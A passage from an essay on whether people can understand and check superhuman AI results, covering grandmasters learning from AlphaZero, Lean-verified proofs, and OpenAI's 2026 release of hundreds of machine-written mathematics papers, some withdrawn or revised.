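| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
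| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king. That weakness later made it worth giving up White's queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six on the usual scale.

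Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, and no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. The second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to expect a strange answer, although the team thinks this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

If the improvement is real, teaching can raise the comprehensibility ceiling, though perhaps not by much. The players were among the best in the world at chess, and they still missed more than half of the moves after the lesson. An overseer has an easier job, since she only has to judge a move she is shown, and the study didn't test that.

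It also didn't test whether the players could tell when AlphaZero was wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned one of the program's mistakes would have been marked correct for repeating it. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero's results show how strong it is, but it would matter a great deal in a hospital. Doctors who studied a pneumonia model's examples until they agreed with it would have learned to send asthmatics home.

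### Proofs that nobody has followed

A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person understands, if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. People still have to trust that program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. If a file defined "twin prime" as any odd number, Lean would accept a short proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the actual twin prime conjecture would remain unproved.

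So people need to understand what the theorem says, but not its proof. This is a loose ceiling that applies only to the answer. It can still be hard to meet, because a statement in advanced mathematics may rest on a long chain of definitions.

OpenAI published proofs of this kind in August 2026, when it announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's model generated the arguments and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

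The next release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that many, but not all, of the proofs had Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned that the others might contain problems. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. People had edited one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

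An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would normally catch a sign error, so these arguments had presumably not been fully checked in it. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, correcting proofs, statements and citations. It says it found the problems in its own audit.

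Outside checking had barely begun that month. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the papers, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the findings and that mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims. Reviewing a major result usually takes months or years.

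Some of the papers will be hard to review. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's reaction to one paper, but it fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correct answers alone made solutions to school mathematics problems unreadable.

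Mathematicians object to more than errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether others can follow the solutions well enough to build on them. Work on a hard problem often produces a new technique or a link between two fields, which can be worth more than the answer. A proof that only a computer has checked shows that the theorem is true, but it may not give anyone ideas for proving others. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to human checking that starts only after hundreds of machine-written papers have been released, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

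OpenAI has promised workshops on understanding the results, and better explanations in future releases. Releasing proofs first and explaining them later seems sensible when Lean has checked them. Mathematicians can rely on the theorems now and work out later why they are true, much as Go players did with move 37. The papers that neither Lean nor a mathematician had checked had no measured outcome to trust, and a ceiling would have held them back until somebody could follow them. One of the problems OpenAI claims to have solved had been open since the 1940s, so waiting a few more months would have done very little harm.
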